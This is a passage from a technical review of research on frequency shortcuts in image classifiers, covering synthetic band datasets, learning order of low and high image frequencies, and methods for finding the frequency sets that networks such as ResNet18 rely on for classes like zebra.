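Calling this a shortcut is debatable. After filtering, a C1 picture in Syn_B1 contains only B4, a C3 picture only B1, and a C2 picture both. The rule "B1 together with something finer" picks out C2 in the filtered pictures and also in the full ones, apart from the diagonal pattern that marks C0. This rule follows from how the researchers built the classes. In Geirhos and colleagues' example with stars and moons, position was a shortcut because it failed once the objects moved. This experiment has no test on which the two-band rule fails. It shows that the networks can do without much of the available information, but not that a better rule was available.

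In Syn_B3, the share of C2 pictures that ResNet18 labels C3 rises by 26.6 points. When only B3 and B4 are kept, a C2 picture that happened to contain nothing from B4 is left with B3 alone, which makes it a C3 picture. Some of the drop in C2 accuracy may therefore come from the pictures and not from the network's reliance on the missing bands. In the same row, the share labelled C1 falls by 8.6 points, so the network must have mislabelled at least 8.6% of the C2 pictures as C1 before any filtering. The matrix shows only changes, not how accurate the network was before filtering.

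C1 in Syn_B4 is the clearest exception to the claim that two bands are enough. These pictures keep only B1 after filtering. The absence of B4 still separates them from C2, yet ResNet18 loses 47.2 points, most of them to C2. The other three networks lose 25 to 37 points. They evidently needed the middle bands to recognise C1. The one-point gain for C2 in the same test is also less meaningful, because ResNet18 now gives that label to many C1 pictures too. ResNet9 instead labels the lost C1 pictures as C0. Its rate for C2 falls by only 1.8 points, which a general drift towards the label C2 can't explain.

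Wang's poster *Frequency Analysis of Neural Network* describes the same datasets and reports that removing a single band had little effect on AlexNet. It also says that networks assign a picture to C1 by default when it has no special characteristics. The results for Syn_B4 don't fit this account well, because the stripped C1 pictures were classified as C2 or C0.

The matrices also fit the suspicion that networks recognise C3 partly by what it lacks. In Syn_B3, C1 pictures contain no frequencies from B3, and filtering leaves them with only B4, or with nothing if they had no B4. Even so, the share labelled C3 rises by 9 to 20 points, depending on the network. For these pictures, the absence of coarse stripes seems to matter more than whether B3 is present. However, the change affects only a minority of the pictures, and imperfect filtering may have left traces in B3.

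### Letting the network choose between equal cues

A more direct way to find out which cues networks prefer is to train them on images where several cues predict the label equally well, then test them on images where the cues disagree. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using coloured shapes on a black background. In one version of the training set, colour, shape, size and orientation always change together, so any one of them is enough to identify all three classes. The test set contains every combination. If the training images in class 1 are small, those in class 2 are triangular and those in class 3 are blue, a network that assigns a small blue triangle to class 3 is going by colour.

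To measure the preference, the researchers score the same predictions against several sets of labels, one defined by colour, one by shape, and so on. A network that uses only colour scores 100% on the colour labels and 33.3% on each of the others, because its predictions match those only by chance.

The researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer, ten times each from different starting weights. All three scored close to 100% on colour. ResNet20 also picked up some information about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks used size instead. In a similar test on photographs of faces, none of the labelled cues (age, gender and ethnicity) fully explained the networks' accuracy. The researchers suspected a further cue that nobody had labelled, and a frequency shortcut could go unnoticed for the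 same reason.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preferences to a cue's complexity, measured by the length of its shortest description. They argue that far more settings of the weights use the simple cues, so training is more likely to end at one of those settings. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) instead suggests that the preference comes from how quickly a cue is learned. Its network preferred a low-level cue to abstract symbols when both were equally present, and it also took far more epochs to learn the symbols on their own. When the researchers made the low-level cue unreliable, the network started to use the symbols too.

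We can learn little about image frequencies from either study, because a preference for colour isn't evidence of a preference for low frequencies. The colour of a shape on a black background is visible in the average brightness of the red, green and blue channels, which is the image's zero-frequency component, but it is also visible at every other frequency the shape contains.

### Predictivity and availability

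When two cues predict the label equally well, an experiment can show which one a network relies on more, but not how strong that tendency is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how much a network relies on a cue that is easier to use when another cue predicts the label better. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Wang and colleagues' datasets do not vary either property independently.

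Hermann and colleagues start with two hidden numbers per example, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. Each tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that its sign gives the correct class. They then multiply each number by a strength $\alpha$, spread it along a random direction in a space of 100 input values, and add the two results:

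$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive. The researchers can also pass a feature through several nonlinear layers, which makes it less available.

A good classifier should make some use of both features, so relying on the shortcut isn't an error in itself. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the ideal classifier for the same data. They score decisions on 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ from −1 (following only the core feature) to +1 (following only the shortcut). The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the ideal classifier's score.

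They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and trained an eight-layer fully connected ReLU network on 3,200 examples. When the shortcut was equally predictive, the network relied more on whichever feature was stronger in the input. It could also rely more on a less predictive shortcut if that shortcut was strong enough. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks showed a larger bias. Linear networks showed much less bias than nonlinear ones. They were fully connected, so this doesn't contradict Pinson and colleagues' finding that a linear convolutional network favours strong frequencies.

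Hermann and colleagues also derive the trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, using several approximations. If $\mu$ is the distance of a feature's class average from zero, in standard deviations, the network depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when

$$\alpha_s\,\mu_s>\alpha_c\,\mu_c$$

Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to $\mu$ values of 1.28 and 1.04. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as strong.

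Strength naturally corresponds to the amplitude of an image frequency, though Hermann and colleagues don't make the calculation below. Stripes with 2 cycles typically have four times the amplitude of stripes with 8. With that difference, a coarse pattern that gave the right class only 63% of the time would match a fine pattern that was right 90% of the time. Convolutional networks may not follow the formula, but it shows how they could favour low frequencies in photographs simply because those frequencies are stronger.

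The effect also appears in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square at random positions in an image and used the colour of each to encode one of the two features. ResNet18 relied more on the circle as they made it larger. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the model relied more on the circle even if its colour was the less reliable guide to the class. This may help explain why classifiers often rely on the background, which usually covers more of the image than the object.

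### Coarse against fine

None of these designs sets a coarse pattern against an equally predictive fine one, though one of Hermann and colleagues' experiments comes fairly close. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The networks had to classify the bird, which indicated the right label 99% of the time, while the researchers varied how often the background matched the label. They also blurred only the background, using a low-pass filter that at its strongest removed everything above 2 cycles per image. They then tested the networks on pictures in which bird and background disagreed.

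Removing more fine detail from the background made the networks rely more on the bird. So high image frequencies can make a cue more available, even though they are weaker than low ones. But blurring also makes the background harder to recognize and leaves the bird as the only sharp object in the picture, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a test that separates low and high frequencies more cleanly. In photographs from the STL10 dataset, the researchers kept either the lowest 30% of the frequency range or everything above it, and replaced the rest with frequencies from other, randomly chosen photographs. Each image still had a full spectrum, but only the kept part matched its label. A ResNet18 reached high training accuracy in both cases. The network trained to use the low frequencies generalised better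 and was more robust than the one trained to use the high frequencies, which did poorly on the validation images.

In these photographs, the low and high frequency ranges predict the label about equally well during training but not on new pictures. A fair comparison would need synthetic images in which every class has a coarse and a fine pattern of equal strength, each fully predictive of the label. The test images would combine the coarse pattern of one class with the fine pattern of another.

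## Learning order on natural images

Nobody chooses which frequencies a class of photographs contains. In photographs, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the image frequency. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found an approximate power law of this kind even in small patches of cotton texture. Energy is the square of amplitude, so it falls roughly as $1/f^2$.

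If power falls off as $1/f^2$ in an image 32 pixels wide, then, leaving out overall brightness, frequencies up to 4 cycles per image make up about 5% of the spectrum but contain 54% of the energy. Frequencies up to 12 cycles make up 43% of the spectrum and contain 88% of the energy. A network that responded first to the strongest frequencies would therefore start with the low ones.

### Comparing the spectra of classes

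All classes share this slope, so a class's own spectrum mostly looks like that of any other photograph. Wang and colleagues bring out the differences by comparing classes with each other at one frequency at a time. They call their measure the accumulative difference of class-wise average spectrum, or ADCS. For a class $c$ it is

$$\text{ADCS}^{c}(u,v)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(E_c(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\bigr)$$

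where $E_c(u,v)$ is the average amplitude at that frequency over all images of the class. The sign function turns each difference into +1 or −1, or into 0 for a tie. In other words, the measure counts the classes with less amplitude and subtracts the number with more. With ten classes, one that has more than eight others and less than one scores $8-1=+7$, on a scale from −9 to +9.

ADCS averages spectra without their phases, so it can detect textures such as zebra stripes, whose position varies between images. The class averages in the linear theory miss these textures.

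The count doesn't reflect the size of the differences. A class scores +9 whether it exceeds the other nine by 1% or by 80%. Because the measure is a ranking, the ten classes always receive the values −9, −7, −5 and so on up to +9 when there are no ties, even at a frequency where they hardly differ. A single high value therefore means little, and a class stands out only if its value stays high or low over a wide region of the spectrum. Even then, the map doesn't show how much the images within the class vary, which also affects how useful the difference is.

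### Zebras and hummingbirds

In ImageNet-10, Wang and colleagues picked out two classes with distinctive maps. The zebra class had more energy than most others at middle and high frequencies. The hummingbird class, according to the paper's main text, had much less energy than the others across almost the whole spectrum. The researchers predicted that networks would learn both classes early.

The researchers trained a ResNet18 for 200 epochs and tested it repeatedly during the first 1,200 weight updates, which covered 19,200 images at 16 per update. They used two filtered versions of the test images, one with only the two lower frequency bands and the other with only the two higher ones. "Zebra" generally had the highest precision and "hummingbird" the highest recall, and the researchers concluded that the network learned these two classes faster than the rest.

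Precision and recall can each be high for a class that a network has barely learned. If the network labels only five pictures "zebra" and all five are zebras, its precision is 100%, even if it missed 45 others. If it labels most pictures "hummingbird", its recall for hummingbirds is high even though many of those labels are wrong. The F1 score, which the same researchers used for their synthetic images, would have avoided both problems because it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

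Filtering makes the hummingbird result particularly doubtful. It removes energy from every picture, and under the $1/f$ rule the upper two bands of a picture 224 pixels wide hold less than a fifth of the energy. If hummingbirds are the low-energy class, the network may have learned to recognize them by their low energy. It would then label many high-pass pictures "hummingbird", including pictures of trucks, and its recall for hummingbirds would be high. This explanation is speculative, but the network also mislabels unfiltered pictures as hummingbirds. Once fully trained, ResNet18 gave that label to 8 of the 450 unfiltered test pictures of other classes, and gave "zebra" to only 1.

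Results for two other networks count against this explanation. Wang and colleagues report generally higher precision as well as recall for both classes in ResNet50 and VGG16. A network that labelled everything "hummingbird" would have low precision for that class. But the results appear as colour maps without printed values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

The paper also contradicts itself about the hummingbird spectrum. Its supplement says that the ox class has high energy at many high frequencies, "though not as high as that of 'humming bird'". If the supplement is right, filtering would not make other pictures look like hummingbirds, and the high recall could reflect early use of fine detail. If the main text is right, the network may be responding to a lack of energy. Hummingbirds have an unusual spectrum in both accounts, but the explanation of why the network learned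 them early depends on which account is right.

An unusual spectrum also doesn't guarantee that a class will be learned early. Siamese cats have more low-frequency energy than other classes, yet they are not among the first classes learned. Wang and colleagues caution that ADCS describes a dataset and should not be used to directly predict which class a network will learn first.

### Evidence for low frequencies first

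The ImageNet-10 experiment compares learning order across classes, whereas most other work compares it across frequency bands, averaged over all classes. Much of that work finds that models learn low frequencies earlier than high ones.

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Haohan Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with randomly shuffled labels. During training, they tested both networks on low-pass versions of the training images. After the first epoch, the network with correct labels recognised about 40% of the images from frequencies up to 4 cycles, the lowest 5% of the spectrum. The network with shuffled labels learned almost nothing that helped it classify the low-pass images, though it eventually memorised the full images.

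Both networks were trained on the same images, with the same energy at every frequency. For a network to classify by low frequencies, those frequencies must therefore be related to the labels as well as strong. The researchers suggest that this relation is more general at low frequencies because people assembled and labelled the datasets, and that using it reduces the loss fastest at the start of training.

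To check this, they trained networks on only low-pass or only high-pass images and tested them on complete ones. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) did the reverse in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, training on complete images and testing on filtered ones. The table shows both sets of results as ResNet18 accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The cut-off is the radius, in cycles per image, that separates low from high frequencies.

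| Cut-off | Trained on low, tested on complete | Trained on high, tested on complete | Trained on complete, tested on low | Trained on complete, tested on high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% | 15.9% | 84.2% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% | 33.8% | 45.4% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% | 83.0% | 23.6% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% | 91.5% | 10.2% |

Haohan Wang and colleagues take the first two columns of results as evidence that low frequencies generalise much better. The last column makes the size of that advantage less certain. At a cut-off of 4, the high-pass images contain enough information for 84% accuracy, but a network trained on them classifies only 20% of the complete images correctly. This must be partly because the complete images contain strong low frequencies that the network has never seen. The change is milder for a network trained on low-pass images, because the complete images add only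 weak high frequencies.

The lowest frequencies also seem to matter more early in training than late. After one epoch, the network in the first study classified about 40% of images correctly from these frequencies alone, while the finished network in the second study classified only 16% correctly. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from training images and the second from test images, and the two studies used different training settings.

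Amplitude may still explain part of the early preference. Haohan Wang and colleagues found that networks picked up more from both low and high frequencies when trained with batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network to a common mean and spread. They propose that rescaling helps weak high-frequency signals compete with strong low-frequency ones. Consistent with this, batch normalisation sped up training least when the images contained only the lowest frequencies, where there was no such imbalance to correct. They also suggest that the preference for low frequencies may exist because researchers kept the training methods whose results happened to match human vision and dropped the others.

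### Separating strength from usefulness

Lin and colleagues tracked the order of learning with a different measure. After each epoch, they computed how much a tiny change in each pixel of a test image would change the loss. A Fourier transform of these values shows which image frequencies the loss is most sensitive to. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, sensitivity was highest at low frequencies at first, then moved through the middle frequencies to the high ones within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest during the first 15 epochs. The order was similar for ResNet-18 and for a restricted version of ImageNet.

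At the end of training, the loss was most sensitive to high frequencies, yet the network's accuracy was close to chance on images containing only frequencies above 16 cycles. High frequencies have small amplitudes in photographs, so a network can react strongly to a change in them and still get little useful information from the amount in a photograph.

The researchers then changed the dataset to find out what determines the learning order. They trained sets of convolutional filters to add energy at high frequencies while leaving low frequencies unchanged. In one version, every class received the same filters, so the extra energy was of little use for predicting the label. In the other, each class had its own filters, which in effect added a faint class-specific pattern to its images.

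In the first few epochs, the networks' sensitivity to different frequencies developed similarly on both versions, in a pattern similar to the distribution of energy in the images. The added energy thus made the networks sensitive to high frequencies early on, whether or not it helped with the task. After training, however, accuracy on test images reduced to the frequencies above 12 cycles was 68% with class-specific filters and 16% with shared ones, compared with 27% for a network trained and tested on ordinary CIFAR-10.

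Lin and colleagues conclude that learning priority depends mainly on spectral density, the distribution of energy across frequencies. They also conclude that feature discrimination depends mainly on class consistency, meaning that a frequency component relates to the label in the same way throughout a class. They measure feature discrimination by how little the classes overlap in the values of the network's final internal features.

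Another of their experiments separated the strength of a frequency band from its usefulness for classification. They combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of a picture from a different class, and labelled the result with the class of the high-frequency picture. A network trained on these hybrids reached 64% accuracy on ordinary test pictures filtered to keep only frequencies above 12 cycles, compared with 16% for the baseline ResNet-50. On low-pass pictures with the same cut-off, it performed at chance, while the baseline reached 82%. The network was still most sensitive to low frequencies at the start of training, but its sensitivity shifted to high frequencies sooner than usual.

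This is the study's best evidence that a network responds to strong frequencies before it has learned whether they are useful. It isn't quite conclusive, because the low frequencies in each image always came from a different class than the label. An image with the low frequencies of a cat was never labelled "cat", so those frequencies still gave a little information about the label.

The hybrid results can be consistent with the shuffled-label results, where the network showed no preference for low frequencies. Lin and colleagues measured sensitivity, while Haohan Wang and colleagues measured accuracy. A network can be sensitive to low frequencies from the first epoch without classifying any images correctly from them if they don't predict the labels.

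### Later tests on larger datasets

*EfficientTrain* (2022) speeds up training by beginning with low-frequency content only, based on the idea that networks learn low frequencies first. To test this idea, it trained DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on versions of ImageNet-1k with different amounts of high-frequency content removed, and marked the points in training where the accuracy curves separated. Its extended version, *EfficientTrain++* (2024), suggests that a network given complete images also begins with low frequencies and gradually adds higher ones. However, equal accuracy before the curves separate shows only that a network can do without high frequencies early in training, and a network that has them may use them anyway.

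A more direct test found no early preference for low frequencies. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) found that classifiers learn broad categories before specific ones. When the researchers grouped ImageNet's animal classes into two large categories, ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs to come within 5% of its final accuracy on them, compared with 46 epochs for random groups of the same sizes. To test whether this was because blurred outlines are enough to tell broad categories apart and networks learn those outlines first, they blurred the test images by different amounts. They compared ResNet-50 at epochs 10 and 195, and the transformer ViT-B/16 at epochs 5 and 140. Relative to its accuracy on sharp images at the same epoch, neither network depended more on low frequencies early in training than late, for broad or specific categories.

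This result may come from testing too late. An epoch of ImageNet-1k contains about 25 times as many images as one of CIFAR-10, so the "early" stages in these studies are far apart:

| Study | Network and dataset | Training images processed | Finding at or by this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet18, ImageNet-10 | 19,200 | zebra and hummingbird ahead |
| Haohan Wang and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | about 40% correct from the lowest frequencies |
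| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | about 1 million | sensitivity has moved from low to high frequencies |
| Malashin and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | about 12.8 million | no extra reliance on low frequencies |

ResNet-50 could finish an early low-frequency stage on ImageNet-1k before its tenth epoch, so a measurement at epoch 10 can't rule out such a stage in the first epoch. The number of images seen is only a rough measure of training progress, since a thousand classes take longer to learn than ten.

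Ricci and colleagues studied a different question of order, whether a network learns to use amplitude or phase first. They trained a small fully connected network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first, the network did about equally well on both sets, so it was relying on amplitudes. It did worse on the swapped patches only later, which means that it had begun to use phase. This supports the premise behind ADCS that a network can use differences between amplitude spectra early in training.

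In a further experiment, both classes had the same amplitudes, so only phase could separate them. The network learned much faster when these shared amplitudes had the natural slope than when every frequency was equally strong, even though the slope carried no information about the class. The same happened with a ResNet18 on ten broad categories from ImageNet.

Ricci and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. For a single artificial neuron and pictures with a flat spectrum, they prove that the number of examples needed to learn a class difference hidden in the phases grows roughly as the cube of the number of pixels, so doubling the pixels requires about eight times as many examples. With a sloped spectrum, they conjecture that the number grows almost in proportion to the pixels, provided that the informative frequency is among the strong ones. The neuron first picks up all the strong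 frequencies and then drops those that don't help. In photographs the strong frequencies are the low ones, so the theory implies that useful low-frequency structure is learned earlier, although they did not compare low with high frequencies.

### How both findings can hold

A preference for low frequencies on average is compatible with an early use of high frequencies for particular classes. Suppose the average amplitude is 40 units at 2 cycles per image and 5 units at 16 cycles, as the $1/f$ rule suggests. These invented numbers show how two classes could differ from the rest of the dataset:

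| Class | Difference at 2 cycles | Difference at 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Typical class | 10% of 40 = 4 units | 10% of 5 = 0.5 units |
| Zebra | 5% of 40 = 2 units | 80% of 5 = 4 units |

If a network learns the largest differences first, it will start with low frequencies for the typical class and high frequencies for the zebra class. Averaged over ten mostly typical classes, it would appear to learn low frequencies first. ADCS would not show why, because the zebra class could score +9 at both low and high frequencies.

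The size of the difference only approximates what gradient descent responds to, because variation within a class also matters. The hybrid images suggest that a network responds to strong frequencies before it has learned which of them are useful. Still, the example helps reconcile the claim that the data determine the learning order with the claim that networks learn low frequencies first, because the data in most photographs favour low frequencies. The synthetic datasets removed much of that advantage by giving one class its own frequency band.

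The order in which a network learns frequencies does not determine whether the early ones are good to rely on. Şirin and colleagues find that in texture datasets, the low frequencies are the shortcut. A network can also keep using an early cue later in training. The fully trained ResNet18 still recognised 80% of the zebras from 5% of the frequencies.

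## Finding shortcuts in trained networks by filtering test images

The 80% figure for zebras comes from testing ResNet18 on pictures filtered with the zebra's dominant frequency map. Filtered pictures are unlike anything in the network's training set, which makes the results hard to interpret.

### Removing one frequency at a time

Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) used a forerunner of the method for ranking frequencies in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They removed frequencies from every test image and used the drop in accuracy to measure how important those frequencies were. Because removing a single frequency may have too small an effect to notice, they removed rings of neighbouring frequencies, with each ring containing an equal share of the energy. They used five rings for small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, and ten for larger ones. They never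 removed the zero frequency, because doing so severely distorts the image.

The third and fourth rings mattered more than the lower ones on CIFAR-10, but the lower rings mattered more on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes. The results varied more with the dataset than with anything else the researchers tested. However, an average over all classes can hide a shortcut that the network uses for only one class.

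The 2023 algorithm by Wang and colleagues avoids this by ranking the frequencies for each class separately. It removes a frequency from all three colour channels, records the rise in loss, and puts the frequency back before testing the next one. In the main results, the top 5% of the ranking forms the dominant frequency map.

A 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 frequencies, so a 5% map keeps about 2,500 of them. Loss is a better measure than accuracy of the effect of removing a single frequency, because the removal will rarely change the predicted label, but the loss will still reflect a slight fall in the network's confidence.

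The 2023 algorithm puts each frequency back after testing it, so its results don't depend on the order of testing, as those of the 2022 algorithm by Wang and colleagues do. Suppose two frequencies carry the same information, so the network can do without one of them but not both. The 2022 algorithm discards whichever it tests first, which makes the other look essential. The 2023 algorithm tests each one with all the other frequencies present, which has the drawback of making both look unimportant.

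### What ResNet18 recognises from 5% of the frequencies

ImageNet-10 has 50 test images per class, and therefore 450 images of other classes. These are the results for ResNet18, with a separate 5% map for each class:

| Class | True positive rate, complete images | True positive rate, filtered | False positive rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| Zebra | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.118 |
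| Container ship | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.189 |
| Hummingbird | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Tailed frog | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Airliner | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Trailer truck | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Ox | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.031 |
| Golden retriever | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Wagon | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues identify shortcuts for the zebra and container ship classes, which have higher true-positive and false-positive rates than most other classes. They count false positives as evidence because a network that classifies other images as zebras when only these frequencies remain must associate the frequencies with zebras. For six of the ten classes, the network recognised at most 7 of the 50 images when they were filtered with the 5% map.

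The true positive rates are imprecise because each comes from only 50 images. The network recognised 40 of the 50 zebras, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, and 27 of the 50 container ships, which gives an interval of 40% to 67%. The false positive rates are more precise because they come from 450 images. For the zebra, the interval is about 9% to 15%. These intervals don't account for differences between training runs, and a second ResNet18 trained from other starting weights might use different frequencies.

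The size of the map also affects which classes appear to have shortcuts. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the top 1% and top 10% of frequencies. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate.

| Class | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 0.84 / 0.113 | 0.80 / 0.036 | 0.92 / 0.056 |
| Zebra | 0.38 / 0.082 | 0.80 / 0.118 | 0.90 / 0.116 |
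| Container ship | 0.40 / 0.147 | 0.54 / 0.189 | 0.84 / 0.231 |

With the 1% map, the Siamese cat has almost the same two rates as the zebra has with the 5% map. If the zebra's rates indicate a shortcut, so do the cat's, but only with the smaller map. The researchers don't specify how high either rate has to be to indicate a shortcut, but they suggest setting thresholds for both to automate the decision.

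The result for trailer trucks is odder, because ResNet18 recognised fewer of them as more frequencies were kept. It recognised 12 of the 50 trucks from the top 1% of frequencies, 3 from the top 5% and only 1 from the top 10%. Each larger map contains all the frequencies in the smaller one, plus those ranked next in importance for trucks. The network therefore seems to respond to the filtered image as a whole, rather than simply treating each added frequency as more evidence of a truck.

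### Searching for sets of frequencies

Testing frequencies one at a time can miss a shortcut. Suppose a network's score for "airliner" is 4 if either frequency A or frequency B is present, and frequency C adds 1. The network chooses that label if the score is above 3.

The complete picture scores 5. Removing either A or B alone leaves the score at 5, because the other is still there, while removing only C lowers it to 4. The algorithm therefore ranks C as the most important frequency, even though a picture containing only C scores 1 and fails, while one containing only A scores 4 and passes. To find A or B, the algorithm would have to test the network on pictures containing only a small set of frequencies, instead of removing one frequency at a time.

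In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), Wang and colleagues introduced a hierarchical search, HFSS, that tests frequencies in sets. It begins with large patches of the spectrum. The search samples sets of patches, filters images with each set, and ranks the resulting masks by the loss for the class, with the lowest loss best. It keeps 60% of the frequencies at each stage and moves on to smaller patches. After six stages, the share left is

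$$0.6^6\approx 0.047$$

or a little under 5% of the spectrum. The resulting masks are therefore about the same size as the 2023 maps, but the algorithm has chosen them for how well the network does with nothing else.

For airliners in ImageNet-10, the new search found a mask with a true positive rate of 0.88, compared with 0.08 for the 2023 map. A low rate in the 2023 results is therefore weak evidence that a class has no shortcut. The new search can miss shortcuts too, because its coarse first stages may discard a patch that contains only a few useful frequencies, and the later stages search only what is left.

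HFSS is also much faster than the 2023 algorithm, which has to run the images through the network again for every frequency. This was the main obstacle to using the older algorithm on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, which Wang and colleagues estimated would take 8,500 hours, or almost a year. HFSS searches hierarchically and computes the losses of different classes in parallel, and it took 220 hours, or about nine days.

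For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet-1k, the number of classes with a shortcut depends heavily on the threshold for the true positive rate:

| Threshold | Classes above it, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 343 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.1 is a hundred times the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels, so many of these masks probably preserve information about their class. But it is a low threshold for identifying a shortcut. If a network recognises only 12% of a class's images from a set of frequencies, it needs other information to recognise the rest, so it can hardly be using those frequencies in place of the rest of the image. The 22 classes above 0.5, about 2% of the total, fit the definition better.

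Sampling error also matters at the low threshold. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images per class, so a network with an underlying recognition rate of 5% for a class has about a 4% chance of recognising more than 10% of them. Among several hundred classes just below the threshold, some will pass by chance, while others just above it will fail. The effect is too small to explain most of the 343, but it makes the exact count unreliable.

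### Sufficient frequencies and frequencies the network relies on

A high true positive rate shows that the network can recognise the class from a set of frequencies alone, but not that it relies on them when classifying a complete image. In the airliner example, frequency A is sufficient, but the network doesn't need it because it can use B instead. Similarly, a network that can recognise zebras from their stripes might recognise them equally well from their outlines, in which case the stripes would be redundant rather than a shortcut.

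*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) makes this distinction for networks that classify sound. Its method, FreqReX, searches separately for sufficient frequencies, which are enough to produce the label, and necessary ones, without which the label changes. The paper finds that altering a single frequency is often enough to change a sound's label. HFSS searches only for sufficient sets. The 2023 algorithm combines the two ideas, ranking frequencies by the effect of removing each one and then judging the whole map by how the network performs with only the frequencies in it.

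A similar question arises in research on pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 could make confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, even when people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. It also found that pixels near the border of ImageNet pictures were enough to train and test a network. The paper describes such patterns as valid statistics of the benchmark. A network trained only on border pixels can't reach high accuracy on new pictures unless those pixels indicate the class. But this doesn't show whether a network trained on complete pictures uses the border, because that network can also use the object.

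A simple test for reliance would reverse the filter, removing the 5% of frequencies in the zebra map from the zebra pictures and keeping the other 95%. If ResNet18 still recognised nearly all the zebras, those frequencies would not be necessary. If its accuracy fell sharply, that would be better evidence of reliance than the original test provides, although if the map contains many low frequencies, removing them could also remove most of the picture's energy.

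Researchers could also test the network on full-spectrum pictures that contain conflicting evidence. For example, they could replace the zebra-map frequencies of a truck picture with those of a zebra picture. If the network classified the result as a zebra, a small set of frequencies would have outweighed everything else in the picture. The altered picture would be the single-class counterpart of the hybrid images that Lin and colleagues used to train their networks.

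Wang and colleagues ran a similar informal test with unfiltered photographs. A network trained on ImageNet-10 labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. It labelled a horse "ox", with low confidence in "zebra". Mixing the two pictures increased the confidence in "zebra". They conclude that the network recognises zebras mainly by texture and uses almost no information about their shape.

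The picture of the clothes is good evidence that stripes are enough for the network to predict "zebra", because the picture was unfiltered. The rest of the test is less convincing. ImageNet-10 has no class for people or horses, so the network had to choose among ten wrong answers, and "ox" is a reasonable label for a horse. The result for the mixed picture depends on which original it is compared with. Higher confidence than for the horse alone is expected, because mixing in the clothes added stripes. Higher confidence than for the clothes alone would suggest that the horse's shape helped, which would contradict the conclusion. These are also single examples, and they don't show how the network would classify a zebra with its stripes painted over, which would reveal whether it can recognise the shape.

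### Default answers to unusual pictures

A network may default to one label for images unlike its training data, as Wang's poster suggested for one class in the synthetic datasets. A filtered image may therefore get the right label only because the network gives that label to most images filtered the same way.

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that replacing pixels with a fixed value can add information as well as remove it. They show three versions of a picture, with the most important regions, the least important regions or randomly chosen regions removed. A ResNet-50 misclassified all three, with answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle". It seems to have responded to the pattern of the mask rather than to what was left of the picture.

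Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this problem and found that vision transformers can avoid it, because researchers can leave out some of the image patches instead of painting them black. Frequencies can't be left out in the same way. Every wave runs across the whole frame, so removing one changes pixels everywhere, and the network still receives a complete grid of pixels.

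The false positive rate helps show whether a result is just a default. If ResNet18 called filtered pictures "zebra" regardless of what they contained, it would do so equally often for zebras and for other animals or vehicles, and the ratio of the two rates would be 1. The actual ratio is

$$\frac{40/50}{53/450}\approx 6.8$$

A filtered picture of a zebra is thus nearly seven times as likely to be labelled "zebra" as a filtered picture of something else. For complete pictures, the ratio is about 430. The network must be using information about zebras that survives the filter, so defaulting to "zebra" can't explain the whole result. Still, 53 of the 93 filtered pictures it labelled "zebra" showed something else.

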